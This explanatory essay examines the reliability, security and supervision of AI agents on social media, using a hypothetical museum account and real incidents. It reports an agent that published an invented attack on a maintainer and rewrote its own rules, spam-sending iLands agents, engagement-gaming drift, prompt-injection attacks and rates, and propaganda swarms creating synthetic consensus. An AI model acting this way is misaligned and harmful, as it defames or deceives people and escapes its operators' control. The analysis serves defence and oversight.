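By 2026 researchers had written much harder tests. Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Fable 5.1 (September 2026) includes results for OSWorld 2.0, where an agent may take up to 500 actions on each of 108 long tasks. Fable 5.1 earned 77.9% of the available partial credit but got every part right in only 41.7% of its attempts. In AutomationBench, an agent receives one instruction and has to work out how to carry it out in a simulated company's software, making dozens of requests that depend on one another and ignoring planted distractions. Fable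 5.1 succeeded on 31.4% of the tasks, up from 17% for Fable 5. The OSWorld scores from 2025 and 2026 come from different tasks, so they are not comparable even though they look similar.

A third test, Toolathlon, can be used to check the independence assumption. It has 108 tasks in areas such as office work, online shops and web research. Fable 5.1 succeeded in 77.8% of its attempts, which took about 24 turns each. If every turn had to succeed and the turns were independent, each turn would succeed about 98.9% of the time, close to the 99% in the textbook calculation.

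The failures were concentrated in particular tasks. Anthropic ran every task three times. If each attempt had the same independent 77.8% chance of success, the model would have succeeded all three times on 47% of the tasks and at least once on 99%. It actually succeeded all three times on 73.1% and at least once on only 81.5%. It did most tasks reliably and failed about two thirds of the others every time. An operator who has seen an agent do a job properly a few times therefore has some reason to trust it with that job, but not with a different one. Telling it to try again after a failure will often be useless.

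Anthropic has also tested a version of the model with reduced safety training by having it run a campaign on simulated social media platforms. The campaign lasted several simulated weeks, during which the software banned accounts and limited how often the model could post. The model scored close to the maximum. But another copy of Claude simulated the people the model was trying to influence, so the test measured whether the model could keep a campaign going, not whether real people would have listened.

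### Counting replies instead of visitors

Unlike an agent in a benchmark, the museum's agent has no program that checks whether it finished its task. It cannot see how many people visit the museum, so it judges its posts by the platform's counts of likes, replies, reposts and views, which measure engagement.

Engagement has some connection with visits, since people have to hear about an exhibition before they can come, but the connection is loose. Wednesday's puzzle got 200 replies from all over the world, perhaps six from people who live near the museum. Monday's photograph with the closing date got twelve likes, nine from local people. If one in three of the local people who respond visits, the puzzle brings in two visitors and the photograph three. The agent's notes record only the total replies and likes, so on Saturday it revises the plan to schedule a puzzle every day and drop the closing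 date.

In this case the agent followed the figures correctly, but the figures were a poor measure of the aim. Economists call this problem Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure stops being a good measure once people make it a target. Testing many options makes the problem worse. An agent that tests fifty kinds of post and keeps the one with the most replies will tend to end up with a kind that is unusually good at getting replies, but there is no reason to expect it to be unusually good at bringing visitors to a museum.

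The feed's ranking reinforces the agent's preference for puzzles. X ranks a post higher if it is likely to provoke replies, so more people see it and reply. The agent then treats the higher count as further evidence that puzzles attract replies.

Some TikTok and Instagram accounts already use automation to test, quickly and repeatedly, what the ranking systems and the audience respond to, as Stanusch and colleagues found. Some of the accounts they studied had settled on a single formula, such as realistic footage of Donald Trump as a toddler, and posted it repeatedly with slight changes. People may well have chosen those formulas, and people chased engagement long before there were agents. But a press officer who did this for a museum could at least see that the posts weren't bringing in visitors.

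To fix this, the museum could give the agent its ticket sales. These are much closer to what the museum wants, but they respond slowly and change for many other reasons, as when rain may have caused a busy Saturday. Ticket sales are also still a stand-in, and an agent could raise them by promising free coffee that the museum does not serve. If the figures come as customer records instead of a daily total, the agent also has access to private data, which matters once strangers try to control the agent.

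### Instructions from strangers

Anyone on the platform can give the museum's agent text to read by replying to it. A reply can contain a prompt injection, which is text written so that an agent treats it as an instruction. A stranger might use one to try to make the agent announce that entry is free, or send them what it has saved about visitors.

An attacker can give an agent instructions through a comment because the model receives everything as text. OpenAI's *Improving instruction hierarchy in frontier LLMs* (2026) lists several sources of instructions: safety policies, the developer, the user and information found online. Developers label text by source and train the model to prioritize the most trusted source, but training doesn't guarantee that it will. An ordinary program that displays a comment can't obey it, but a model has to interpret the comment before replying, and sometimes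 the comment affects what the model does next.

In September 2022, Twitter users found that they could redirect a bot built to reply to posts about remote work. The bot used OpenAI's GPT-3 model, and users got it to accept responsibility for the Challenger space shuttle disaster. It could do little except embarrass its owner, but an agent may also be able to delete posts, read private messages or write to other people.

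A social media account is unusually exposed to attack because it is meant to attract replies from strangers, and the agent has to read them to do its job. The attacker doesn't need to know that the museum exists. Anthropic points out that one malicious email can compromise every agent that summarises an inbox containing it. Similarly, one malicious post about cycling could reach every agent that searches for posts on that topic.

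Models have become much harder to fool. The Hacker News (2026) reported in July on GPT-Red, a model that OpenAI built to attack its other models. An early version found a class of attack that worked more than 95% of the time on GPT-5.1, released in November 2025, but less than 10% of the time on GPT-5.6 Sol. Attacks hidden in other people's content remain more effective than those typed into a chat, according to TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026). About 0.05% of GPT-Red's direct attacks succeeded against GPT-5.6 Sol, compared with an average of 3.77% for attacks in material that an agent processes. The second figure is more relevant to the museum, because its agent receives replies as material to process.

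Anthropic's September system card has the best comparison of how well different developers' models resist attacks. The security company Gray Swan tested the models with 1,804 attacks collected from public competitions. Against Fable 5.1, attackers succeeded 0.1% of the time with one attempt and 1.0% of the time with up to 15. The most resistant model from another developer was Gemini 3.7 Flash, against which attackers succeeded 9.2% of the time with up to 15 attempts. For most of the other models, the rate was between 24% and 53%. The attacks that succeeded against Fable 5.1 were mostly in tasks where it operated a computer through the screen (4.1% with up to 15 attempts). None succeeded when it worked through tools, which is a reason for the museum to connect its agent through the platform's API instead of having it operate a browser.

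These rates are hard to translate into a risk for a particular account. At 0.1%, one in a thousand attempts would succeed on average, and anyone can reply to a museum for free. But attackers who keep trying are more likely to be noticed, and they usually can't practise on the agent in private. The benchmark also covers serious harms such as leaked data and unintended payments, and getting an agent to post something silly may be easier. A fixed set of known attacks also can't show how a model will do against new ones. Constantin (2026) reported in *AI agent security* that in July 2026, four research teams compromised AI agents in four different ways within ten days, one of them by poisoning an agent's memory.

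### Meta's Rule of Two

Since no model resists every attack, designers also try to limit what a successful one can do. Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) offers a simple way to do this. Until models can reliably detect and refuse injected instructions, an agent should have no more than two of the following properties in any one session:

- it processes untrustworthy input;
- it has access to sensitive systems or private data;
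- it can change things or communicate with the outside world.

The rule is based on how the worst attacks work. In Meta's example, a spam email contains an instruction to collect a user's private messages and forward them to the attacker. The attack works only if the spam reaches the agent, the inbox holds sensitive messages, and the agent has a tool that can send them out. Removing any one of these conditions stops the attack, even if the model would follow the instruction.

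The museum has three ways to comply. It can deny the agent access to visitors' data and private messages, so that the agent can read replies and publish posts but has no private information to leak. It can let the agent read everything but only draft posts, which a person then publishes. Or it can hide all text by strangers from the agent and show it only the numbers of likes and views, but then the agent can no longer answer the question about the lift.

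Keeping the agent away from private data best suits an account meant to talk to the public. But an agent that works through a logged-in browser can usually open the account's private messages too, which gives it all three properties. Meta's example of a browsing assistant without sensitive access runs in an isolated browser with no saved logins. The museum would need a key that allows only posting and replying.

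Saved notes also complicate the rule, which applies to one session at a time. Meta treats a session as new when the agent starts with an empty context window. The museum's agent gets a fresh context window every half hour, then fills it with saved notes. If a stranger's instruction got into those notes on Monday, it is still there on Tuesday, when the agent may have different permissions. Starting a new session protects the museum only if the old notes are left out or someone has checked them.

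The rule also does not prevent harmful posts, which are probably what a social media manager worries about most. An agent that reads replies and publishes posts has only two of the three properties, so it complies with the rule, but a stranger may still get it to tell thousands of followers that entry is free. Meta acknowledges that the rule does not cover spam, the agent's own mistakes or misinformation in its responses. The rule was designed to prevent data theft and system hijacking, but a public account can also do damage through what it posts.

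Meta says an agent that needs all three properties at once should not act autonomously and must have, at a minimum, a person's approval or some other reliable check. Meta also warns that such a design can fail if the user confirms a request without reading it.

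## What supervision does and what is lost without it

Meta's minimum safeguard for the riskiest agents is human approval before the agent acts. Approval is one kind of supervision, and the most demanding. Supervision is a person's ability to see, approve, correct or stop an agent's actions in time to matter. How much time there is depends on the action. When the museum's agent invited the cycling club on Thursday, the museum had until Sunday to find out and telephone the club, but if the agent sends a visitor a rude reply, the museum has only until the visitor reads it.

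### Four kinds of supervision

When actions need approval, the control program holds each request until a person accepts it. A careful approver can stop a bad post before anyone outside sees it, even if nobody foresaw the problem. But each action takes some of a person's time and has to wait until that person is available, so someone who asks about the lift at nine in the evening gets an answer the next morning.

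One way to supervise an agent is to watch it work and stop it when something goes wrong. Because the agent acts immediately, the watcher usually notices the first mistake too late to prevent it and tries to prevent the next one. Someone has to be awake while the agent runs, and the method of stopping it has to work even if the agent doesn't follow instructions. Revoking its access to the account does this, but telling it to stop may not.

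Review happens after the agent has acted, such as when a staff member reads the week's log on Friday. The reviewer can delete a post, or correct the note with the wrong closing time before the agent repeats it for another week. A Friday review would have been early enough for the cycling invitation.

The operator can also set limits before the agent starts, such as the museum's maximum of four posts a day. A program enforces these limits day and night at almost no cost, but they cover only the problems somebody anticipated. It also matters whether a limit is enforced outside the model. Scientific American's *OpenClaw* mentions a user who planned to give an agent a prepaid card with a $100 limit. Nobody could talk the agent into spending more than that on the card. With an ordinary card and a written instruction to spend no more than $100, the limit would hold only as long as the model followed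 the instruction.

*Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) assigns approval and limits to different levels of autonomy. At level A2, an agent needs a person's approval or an equivalent outside confirmation before each consequential action. At A3 it acts alone within set limits, and at A4 it can also pass some of its authority to other agents.

### Five roles for the user

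*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) grades agents by what their user still does. Engineers have long used scales like this. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026), which adopts Feng and colleagues' levels, traces such scales to Sheridan and Verplank's ten-level scale for remotely controlling undersea machines.

The museum could run the same account, with the same model and tools, at any of the five levels.

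| Level | User's role | What happens on the museum's account | What the staff member can do |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Operator | The staff member plans the campaign and asks the agent for drafts or statistics | Everything, since the agent acts only on request |
| 2 | Collaborator | They share a plan. The agent answers routine questions while the staff member writes about the penny-farthing | Edit the plan and take over any task |
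| 3 | Consultant | The agent runs the campaign and asks for advice, such as which objects deserve a post | Comment, ask for changes, pause the agent |
| 4 | Approver | The agent stops only for a password, an obstacle it cannot get past, or an action that needs permission | Accept or refuse |
| 5 | Observer | The agent runs the account until the exhibition closes | Read the log and switch everything off |

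"Operator" in the first row has a narrower meaning than usual. Feng and colleagues use it only for a user who directs every step.

A level 3 agent would probably have mentioned the idea of the cycling invitation while consulting the staff member about its plan. At level 4, the staff member would have heard about it only if they had listed "contacting strangers" as needing permission, or if the model had recognised the invitation as consequential. Feng and colleagues describe this recognition as an open problem, because an agent told to ask before consequential actions may still fail to identify them.

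A user cannot correct a level 5 agent, only switch it off. That also stops its helpful answers about the lift, so a staff member may hesitate to do it over one odd post. Feng and colleagues accept that the risks of such agents may outweigh the benefits in most cases. They suggest that one may be justified in a closed environment, such as a simulation, or where the material is so complex that a person's corrections would make the result worse. Neither condition applies to a museum's public account.

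Feng and colleagues argue that autonomy is a design decision, separate from how capable an agent is. Like Chan and colleagues, they distinguish it from agency, meaning the capacity to form and carry out an intention. An agent that can only use a calculator has little agency, even if it runs unattended for months. An agent's autonomy level is therefore a poor guide to how much damage it could do. An unattended agent that can only like posts could do less damage than a level 4 agent with access to the museum's bank account.

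Feng and colleagues propose certificates that would show others an agent's level. An independent body would test the agent with a person standing by to help, record how much help it requested, and certify the highest level at which it may operate. The developer would have to renew the certificate after adding a new tool or moving the agent to a new environment.

A single level of autonomy may be too coarse for a social media account. The museum could sensibly let the agent answer questions about opening hours by itself, but require it to consult someone about the plan and get approval before spending money. Feng and colleagues also point out that a level 4 agent that earns money after one click of approval is about as risky as a level 5 agent that does so without approval.

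### The cost of reading everything

Suppose an agent takes 400 actions a day, counting every post, reply, like and follow, and a person needs 45 seconds to judge each one. Reviewing the account takes 18,000 seconds, or five hours, a day. A hundred such accounts running seven days a week need 3,500 hours of review a week, so the operator has to employ about 88 reviewers working 40 hours each.

Full review can cost more than the agent. At the museum's rate of about 12 cents a cycle, 400 cycles a day would cost $48 in model fees, while five hours of review at $20 an hour would cost $100. Cheaper models would widen the gap. An operator who bought the agent to save staff time has a reason to stop reviewing its work.

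Watching is no easier at this scale, because a hundred accounts produce 40,000 actions a day, or about one every two seconds around the clock. A person could follow totals and warnings on a screen but could not read the posts.

Suppose that 0.5% of the actions are harmful, or 200 a day. The operator hires three reviewers to check a random 5%. They read 2,000 actions in about 25 hours and can expect to find ten of the harmful ones and miss the other 190.

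Random checks are better for measuring a problem than for stopping it. The sample would usually contain between 4 and 16 harmful actions, so the reviewers could estimate that the overall share was probably between 0.2% and 0.8%. They would also notice common mistakes. An error that the agents repeat 45 times in a day has a 90% chance of appearing in the sample at least once, while a single libelous post has a 5% chance.

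The operator can find more harmful actions in the same 25 hours by choosing which actions to review. Suppose a second model flags 2,000 actions as risky, and these include 150 of the 200 harmful ones. The reviewers then find up to 150 instead of ten. The remaining 50 are of a kind the second model doesn't recognise, so it makes sense to keep some random checks as well.

### Why approvers stop noticing

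These calculations assume that a reviewer recognises every harmful action, which is unlikely when 199 out of 200 are fine. The psychologist Norman Mackworth studied a similar problem in the 1940s, after radar operators in British aircraft had missed submarines. Volunteers watched a pointer move round a dial in small steps and were asked to press a key whenever it jumped twice the usual distance. They missed more jumps after the first half hour.

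People miss more when what they are looking for is rare, as well as when they are tired. In a 2005 experiment, Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner had people search cluttered pictures for tools. They missed 7% of the tools when half of the pictures contained one, and 30% when 1% did. Approving posts is a different task, and reviewers might do better or worse at it, but harmful actions in the example are even rarer than the tools were. At a 30% miss rate, a full staff of 62 reviewers would let through 60 harmful actions a day.

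Research on AI agents contains warnings about this but few measurements. Feng and colleagues list "meaningless rubber stamping" among the unsolved problems of level 4, and suggest that a misaligned agent, one whose aims conflict with its user's, could gradually persuade an inattentive approver to accept riskier actions. Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues (2025), in *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed*, expect people to trust a system too much if it is usually right, particularly when it is wrong. They did not test this, though it fits the older experiments.

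Airport security managers deal with the same problem by inserting fake weapons into screeners' X-ray images. An operator could mix invented bad posts into the approval queue to keep reviewers alert and measure how many they miss. Sending reviewers fewer requests should also help, especially if a larger share of them deserve refusal.

### Moltbook

News reports often describe agents as acting "without supervision", but they rarely distinguish what a person decided from what the agent did. The first case to attract wide attention was Moltbook, an online forum that the entrepreneur Matt Schlicht launched on 28 January 2026. Its rule was that only agents could post and vote, while people could watch. Within days the site was full of manifestos, reflections on consciousness and apparent plots against humanity.

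Most of the agents ran on OpenClaw, a free program by the developer Peter Steinberger that lets people run an agent on their own computers. According to Scientific American, OpenClaw alerts its user only when it needs passwords or payment details, which is close to Feng and colleagues' level 4. A file named SOUL.md describes each agent's personality.

*Agents Unleashed* reports that users directed more than a million agents to open accounts on the forum within the first week, and that either prompts or descriptions in the agents' memory files spurred their posts. An exposed database later showed that about 17,000 people owned the 1.5 million agents then registered, an average of 88 each. Once an agent joined, it checked the site roughly every half hour, and the model could choose which discussion to enter and what to write.

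Many posts involved even less choice by an agent. At first Moltbook couldn't check whether a poster was an agent, and Reece Rogers, a journalist at Wired, got in by copying the commands that agents used. In February the site added a puzzle in garbled text that a model can solve faster than a person, but a person can give it to a model. Researchers at Tsinghua University estimated that people posing as bots produced 54% of the activity. It's unclear whether that figure includes people who told a real agent what to post.

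A single alarming post on Moltbook is therefore weak evidence about what agents do when left alone. Even a genuine post may only imitate the science fiction and internet forums in the model's training data. The site's security problems were more serious. For a time, an unsecured database let anyone take control of any agent, so an owner who wasn't watching could have lost theirs to a stranger.

### The agent that attacked Scott Shambaugh

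In February 2026, an OpenClaw agent named MJ Rathbun offered a speed improvement to matplotlib, a free program for drawing charts that is downloaded about 130 million times a month. Scott Shambaugh, one of the volunteers who maintain it, closed the request. The project requires a person who understands the code to take part in every contribution, and Shambaugh had set this task aside for beginners.

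In *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*, Shambaugh describes how the agent then looked up his past work, searched the internet for personal information and published a post accusing him of prejudice, insecurity and protecting his "little fiefdom". The agent presented invented details as facts. It later published an apology but kept sending code to other projects. About a quarter of the comments Shambaugh saw online took the agent's side, usually where people had linked directly to its blog.

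The operator came forward anonymously in mid-February. The AI Incident Database's *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* (2026) reprints the article in which Shambaugh quotes the operator's statement. The operator had set the agent up as a "social experiment", with its own accounts on an isolated machine, and told it to find and fix bugs in scientific software. The operator also rotated between models from several companies so that no single company could see everything the agent was doing, which removed another possible supervisor.

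By the operator's account, the agent did report back. When it mentioned a comment on its work, the operator usually answered "you respond, dont ask me". The agent was in effect consulting its user, as at level 3, but the user left the decision to the agent. The operator had also told it to blog frequently, so as to read the blog instead of receiving messages. The agent therefore published the attack on the blog that the operator used as a log, where anyone else could read it at the same time.

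The only firm rules in the SOUL.md file were, in cruder language, to avoid being unpleasant and to keep private information private. Other lines described the agent as a "scientific programming God" and instructed it not to "stand down" when it was right. The operator may not have chosen all of this, since the agent could edit the file and the operator claimed not to know when the line about standing down had appeared. According to the statement, the operator did not order the attack or read it before publication. One sentence in the statement reads "I did tell it what to say or how to respond", but the operator probably meant "did not".

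Shambaugh puts the odds at 75% that the agent acted without instruction or approval, 20% that the operator directed or approved the attack, and 5% that a person wrote it while pretending to be an AI. The best evidence that the agent acted alone is Shambaugh's log of its activity. The agent worked at regular intervals, day and night, for 59 hours, and published the attack eight hours in. That makes a human impostor improbable, but the operator could still have sent the agent a short message at any time. Gizmodo's *It's Probably a Bit Much to Say This AI Agent Cyberbullied* is more sceptical, noting that an earlier entry on the blog looked like a template for someone or something to fill in.

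Even if the operator's account is true, the agent's freedom to write the post was only part of the failure. When the operator heard about the bad reactions, they told the agent to "act more professional" and left it running for six days after the attack. The Decoder's *The operator behind the AI agent that defamed an open-source developer* quotes the eventual apology, which was conditional: "If this 'experiment' personally harmed you, I apologize." The post was about 1,100 words long and takes roughly five minutes to read, so supervising this agent would not have taken five hours a day.

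Having a person in charge also did not guarantee that anyone read carefully. Ars Technica, a technology news site, covered the affair in an article containing quotations that an AI tool had made up and attributed to Shambaugh. The article ran under human bylines. The site withdrew it, and its reporter apologised and took responsibility.

### The iLands agents

In September 2026, agents from a start-up called iLands began emailing strangers to ask for work. At least six contacted Smith (2026), a writer, within two days. Tedium's *The Worst Spam Emails* (2026) explains that they offered to do research and wanted money for tokens, the units in which their computing is billed. *AI Agent Platform Reinvents Spam, Floods Inboxes Worldwide* (Koebler, 2026) describes agents that did useless tasks and then begged for money.

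A person had designed the agents' need for money. In a statement that Smith reproduced, the founder, Kaixin Tang, calls iLands a shared world for agents and people where tokens are "basically metabolism". A new agent gets between 3,000 and 10,000 tokens, worth about $1 per thousand, and has to earn more by making things or taking on tasks. When its balance reaches zero, it goes into "Deep Rest", from which it can recover. Tang said the average agent spends about 230 tokens a day, so one with no income would run out in two to six weeks.

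The agents apparently chose whom to write to and what to offer within that design, although the company may have suggested both. Tang wrote that the aim was to give agents "a real shot at developing and creating on their own". But an agent with email, no customers and a shrinking balance will predictably write to strangers. The museum's agent drifted towards puzzles because its results were measured by counting replies, and the token balance had a similar effect on these agents.

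The emails could have been a publicity stunt, since they advertised iLands to people who write about technology. The agents' need for money was probably less urgent than it sounded, because only 173 of more than 27,000 were in Deep Rest and the company was still paying much of the computing bill. The incentive and the publicity could both have played a part, and the emails don't show which mattered more to the company.

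Limits on each agent would have done little for the recipients, so somebody has to supervise the total number of emails. If each of 27,000 agents sends one polite email a day, strangers receive 27,000 emails a day, even though no single agent is behaving outrageously.

That same month, jaz (2026), a volunteer administrator of a Welsh server on the social network Mastodon, described suspending an agent for trying to create an account. The agent appealed, arguing that it had done none of the activities the rules banned, such as automated hashtag posting. It also emailed the server's help line. Whoever ran the agent had left the administrator to supervise it. The post doesn't say who that was, so there is no good reason to attribute the agent to iLands.

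### The case against fully autonomous agents

Mitchell and colleagues conclude that developers should not build fully autonomous agents. They grade systems by what the model controls, so an agent that nobody is watching is not necessarily fully autonomous. In a multi-step agent, such as the museum's, the model decides what to do and when, but developers decide which tools exist. A fully autonomous agent can also write and run new code beyond any constraints set in advance. The museum's agent could be at Feng and colleagues' level 5 and still not meet this definition.

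Their argument starts from the claim that an agent gains autonomy only as people give up control. This is almost true by definition. Each step up their scale transfers some decision from the developer or user to the system.

They then argue that risk grows as people give up control. To support this, they reviewed products and research and considered how autonomy affects 14 values, including accuracy, privacy and safety. Errors build up over several steps, an agent with wide access can leak more, and individually safe actions can combine to cause harm. With the first four grades of agent, developers can block dangerous routes, for example by preventing the agent from communicating with third parties. An agent that writes its own code may find a route the developers didn't foresee.

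This classification of risks and benefits is based on reasoning and does not measure how often harm occurs. It is more convincing for comparing versions of the same agent than for comparing different agents. Feng and colleagues' unattended calculator is highly autonomous but almost harmless, while removing the approver from an agent that can already publish to thousands of people increases the risk of harm.

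The next step in the argument is that full autonomy brings no clear benefit to offset the harm. Mitchell and colleagues accept that more autonomous agents can be more helpful and efficient, but believe that semi-autonomous ones offer a better balance of risks and benefits. They acknowledge that some opponents hope fully autonomous systems would help explain human intelligence or compensate for human errors, and that others expect artificial general intelligence to be fully autonomous and to help solve problems such as hunger. They respond that even such a system should leave people some control. A business that wants to save the five hours a day spent on review could do so without letting the agent write unrestricted code.

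Finally, they argue from history that human judgement catches errors that machines miss. In 1980, American warning computers falsely reported more than 2,000 Soviet missiles, and bomber crews rushed to their stations before people compared warning systems and found the mistake. The example supports having people check rare decisions with enormous consequences. It is weaker support for having them approve posts, because the people who found the mistake were not also clearing 400 routine alerts a day.

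One reply to Mitchell and colleagues is that operators don't need to approve an agent's actions if they cap what it can spend or post, log everything it does, and restrict it to actions that somebody can undo. This conflicts with Mitchell and colleagues' position less than it seems to, because they also ask for reliable overrides and clear boundaries, and an agent that cannot escape its limits is not fully autonomous in their sense. The actual disagreement is with people who want a human to approve every action.

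Reversibility is the weakest of the three substitutes on social media. The museum can unfollow an account or correct its opening hours with little harm, but it cannot take back an insult that people have read. A delay would help more. If the control program held every post for ten minutes, a person or a second model could cancel it before anyone saw it, and the agent would still not have to wait for approval.

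A log can prevent harm only if someone reads it and acts. MJ Rathbun's operator had a readable record of the agent's work, heard that people were angry, and kept the agent running. A log can still help establish who was responsible, but that is of limited use to the person the agent has already attacked.

Limits are the best of the three, provided the agent cannot change them. Rathbun could rewrite the file containing its rules, so those rules were closer to suggestions. The museum's limits are in the control program, which the model has no tool to change. Mitchell and colleagues' worry about code that agents write themselves applies here, because an agent that can run any program on the same machine may be able to change the control program too.

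Limits also cannot cover actions that nobody anticipated, though a person who must approve each action can sometimes catch them. The operator could have banned posts that criticise a named person, but somebody who assigns an agent to fix bugs has little reason to think of that rule. Approval takes less of a person's time if the agent can do familiar things freely and must ask only before doing something for the first time, such as writing to a stranger or publishing a post about an individual. An approver who receives three such requests a day has a fair chance of reading them.

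## How agents with a shared goal coordinate

The museum's agent and MJ Rathbun each worked alone. iLands ran thousands of agents, but each asked for money on its own behalf. When agents share a goal, one can publish an argument while the others re-share it, praise it or answer people who object. Someone who sees only the posts may conclude that many people agree.

### Swarms and synthetic consensus

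Schroeder, Cha and colleagues (2026), in *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy*, call such a group a swarm. By their definition, the agents in a malicious swarm

- keep lasting identities and memories;
- coordinate towards shared objectives while varying their tone and content;
- adapt in real time to engagement, to signals from the platform and to what people reply;
- need little human oversight;
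- can operate on several platforms.

Suppose a developer wants a council to close a public swimming pool and sell the land. With a scripted botnet, the developer could have 300 accounts post "Close the pool" with small variations. In a swarm, one account might pose as a retired nurse who chats about gardening for months before mentioning the council's debts, and another as a father who complains about the changing rooms. If residents reply that schools use the pool for lessons, the agents can start recommending another pool with a good bus service. The fox8 accounts fall between the two, since ChatGPT varied their wording but fixed probabilities apparently governed their activity.

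Schroeder and colleagues ran no experiment of their own, and part of what they describe is prediction. They write that one operator could run thousands of personas and that swarms may test millions of variations of a message.

Their main worry is synthetic consensus, the false impression, made by coordinated accounts, that many independent people agree. Every post could be accurate and the impression would still be false, because the deception concerns who is speaking. It can influence people because they form opinions partly from what others seem to think. That is often sensible. The average of many people's judgements can beat an expert's, provided that the judgements are fairly independent. If the errors of *n* people have an average correlation of ρ, their average judgement is about as accurate as that of

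n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

fully independent people. If 300 residents read the same local newspaper and ρ is 0.05, they are worth about 19 independent opinions. The developer's 300 agents all repeat one view, so ρ is 1 and they are worth one. A reader who counts accounts gives both groups the same weight.

Real residents can look coordinated too. They may all post on the evening the council publishes its plan, use the same hashtag and borrow one another's arguments. A residents' association may organise them. But each resident has their own opinion, whereas the developer could make all 300 agents defend the pool with one new instruction. Residents who each use an AI assistant to write their complaints are not a swarm either, because nobody else sets their goals. Schroeder and colleagues acknowledge that a swarm is hard to tell from a grassroots campaign, and outsiders usually can't see who wrote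 the instructions.

### An experiment with ten campaign agents

Orlando and colleagues used their simulated platform, modelled on X, to study how agents coordinate when nobody scripts their tactics. Ten of its 50 users were campaign agents instructed to promote a political candidate and spread a hashtag. The other 40 represented ordinary users, with profiles derived from real Twitter users who discussed the 2020 US election. Half of these 40 were sympathetic to the campaign and half were opposed. All 50 ran on the same language model, Llama 3.3 70B. In each of the 50 rounds, an agent saw up to 100 posts, half from accounts it followed and half chosen at random.

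The experiment had three conditions:

- **Shared goal.** Each campaign agent had the goal and the hashtag but did not know who else was in the campaign.
- **Known teammates.** Each campaign agent also had a list of the other nine.
- **Group planning.** The agents had the list, and every five rounds they reviewed the campaign's results in private. Each proposed three tactics, and a separate agent counted the proposals and sent back the five most popular.

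Orlando and colleagues ran each condition three times for their October 2025 preprint. The campaign agents gave 82% of their re-shares to one another when they had only a shared goal, 96% when they knew who their teammates were, and 94% when they planned together. For the version published in April 2026, they increased the number of runs to ten and found much the same pattern.

| Measure (ten runs) | Shared goal | Known teammates | Group planning | Ordinary agents |
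|---|---|---|---|---|
| Re-shares that went to teammates | 83% | 96% | 95% | – |
| Text similarity | 0.86 | 0.87 | 0.91 | 0.61–0.64 |
| Overlap in posts re-shared | 0.27 | 0.30 | 0.35 | 0.11 |
| Average cascade size | 3.74 | 4.22 | 4.37 | – |
| Audience diversity | 0.62 | 0.62 | 0.61 | – |

If the campaign agents had picked accounts to re-share at random, only 9 in 49 re-shares, or 18%, would have gone to teammates. Most of the coordination was therefore present even when the agents had no list, probably because of the hashtag. At first only campaign agents knew it, so an agent searching for it would have found its teammates' posts.

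Software can measure how similar two posts are by converting each into a list of numbers that represents its meaning. It treats the two lists as arrows and takes the cosine of the angle between them, which is close to 1 when the posts mean nearly the same thing. Campaign agents scored much higher than ordinary agents in every condition (0.89 to 0.91 against about 0.62 in the preprint). Most of this gap comes from the assignment, since agents that all promote one candidate will write similar posts whether or not they know about each other. The rise from 0.86 to 0.87 is statistically significant but tiny, and the test treated every pair of posts as separate evidence even though the same post appears in many pairs.

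The overlap score shows how far two agents re-shared the same posts, with extra weight for posts that few others re-shared.

A cascade is a post together with all the re-shares and comments that descend from it. Average cascade size rose from 3.84 to 4.56 in the preprint and by slightly less in the published version. Part of this growth may come from teammates re-sharing the team's posts, since those re-shares count towards the total. But ordinary agents also re-shared each campaign post more often, an average of 1.19 times with group planning compared with 0.75 times with only a shared goal, although they did not comment more.

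Audience diversity is 1 minus the Gini coefficient, a measure of inequality. A campaign agent scores close to 1 if ordinary agents interact with it about equally often, and close to 0 if one or two of them account for nearly all the interactions. The score hardly changed, so better coordination brought more re-shares without spreading them more evenly across the audience.

The share of original posts containing the hashtag rose from 42% to 54%, but this appears to include the campaign agents' own posts. Opponents may also use a hashtag to complain, so using it doesn't necessarily mean agreeing with it. The published hashtag figures match the preprint's down to the standard deviations, so they probably still come from three runs.

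### Why a list of teammates was nearly enough

Orlando and colleagues conclude that telling agents who their teammates are can produce nearly as much coordination as having them plan together. This holds for re-shares to teammates and fairly well for cascades, where a list of teammates alone produced about three quarters of the growth that came with planning. It does not hold for text similarity or overlap in re-shares, where planning added more than the list did.

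The agents could coordinate through the feed without a private channel. An agent with a list of its teammates could see what they posted and how well each post did, then copy or boost whatever worked. One agent wanted to re-share a post because it had "already gained engagement from several teammates". The planning sessions mostly produced similar advice: boost successful posts, use shared key phrases and promote one another. The sessions added little because ten agents running on the same model were likely to think of these tactics separately.

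The wording of the prompt probably helped too. Agents in the known-teammates condition received the list along with instructions that they "must actively coordinate" with the accounts on it and that "Coordination is not optional". The experiment therefore can't show what effect the list would have by itself. To test that, Orlando and colleagues would need a fourth condition that gave agents the list without these instructions.

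*Emergent Coordination in Multi-Agent Language Models* describes a guessing game in which agents could not communicate directly. Giving each agent a persona made them behave differently from one another. When they were also told to think about what other agents might do, their choices complemented each other in pursuit of the goal.

Alternatively, planning may have added little because 96% of re-shares already went to teammates, leaving little room for improvement. Orlando and colleagues partly addressed this with a larger simulation of 500 agents, 100 of them in the campaign, over 300 rounds. The density of the campaign's network (the proportion of possible links between its members that formed) was 0.028 with a shared goal, 0.044 with known teammates and 0.048 with planning. Knowing teammates still accounted for most of the gain, even though density was far below its maximum, but this simulation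 apparently ran only once per condition.

### "Without human direction"

The University of Southern California, where most of the team works, announced the study in an article by Ballon (2026), *USC Study Finds AI Agents Can Autonomously Coordinate Propaganda Campaigns*. The full headline ends with "Without Human Direction", but Ballon explains that a government or political operative "sets a goal and designates a network of AI agents as a team".

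In the experiment, people chose the candidate, the hashtag, and the team's members and their personas. They also wrote the instruction to cooperate and decided how often to hold planning sessions and how to count the proposals. The agents chose what to write and whose posts to boost, and in the planning condition they also set the tactics for the next five rounds. Nobody approved or corrected the agents' choices while the simulation ran.

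The agents may have had less freedom than this suggests. In an appendix to the preprint, Orlando and colleagues say that a random number generator controlled the selection of actions, while the model generated the content. Elsewhere they write that the agents selected their actions autonomously. The two statements are hard to reconcile unless chance determined which kinds of action an agent could take and the model chose the details.

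"Without human supervision" would be more accurate, because the operator still directs the agents, just as a manager directs sales staff by telling them what to sell and leaving them to work out how. But the operator no longer has to plan the tactics. The programmer of a scripted botnet has to specify which accounts to repost and when, whereas these agents needed only a few paragraphs of instructions to arrive at tactics familiar from real influence operations.

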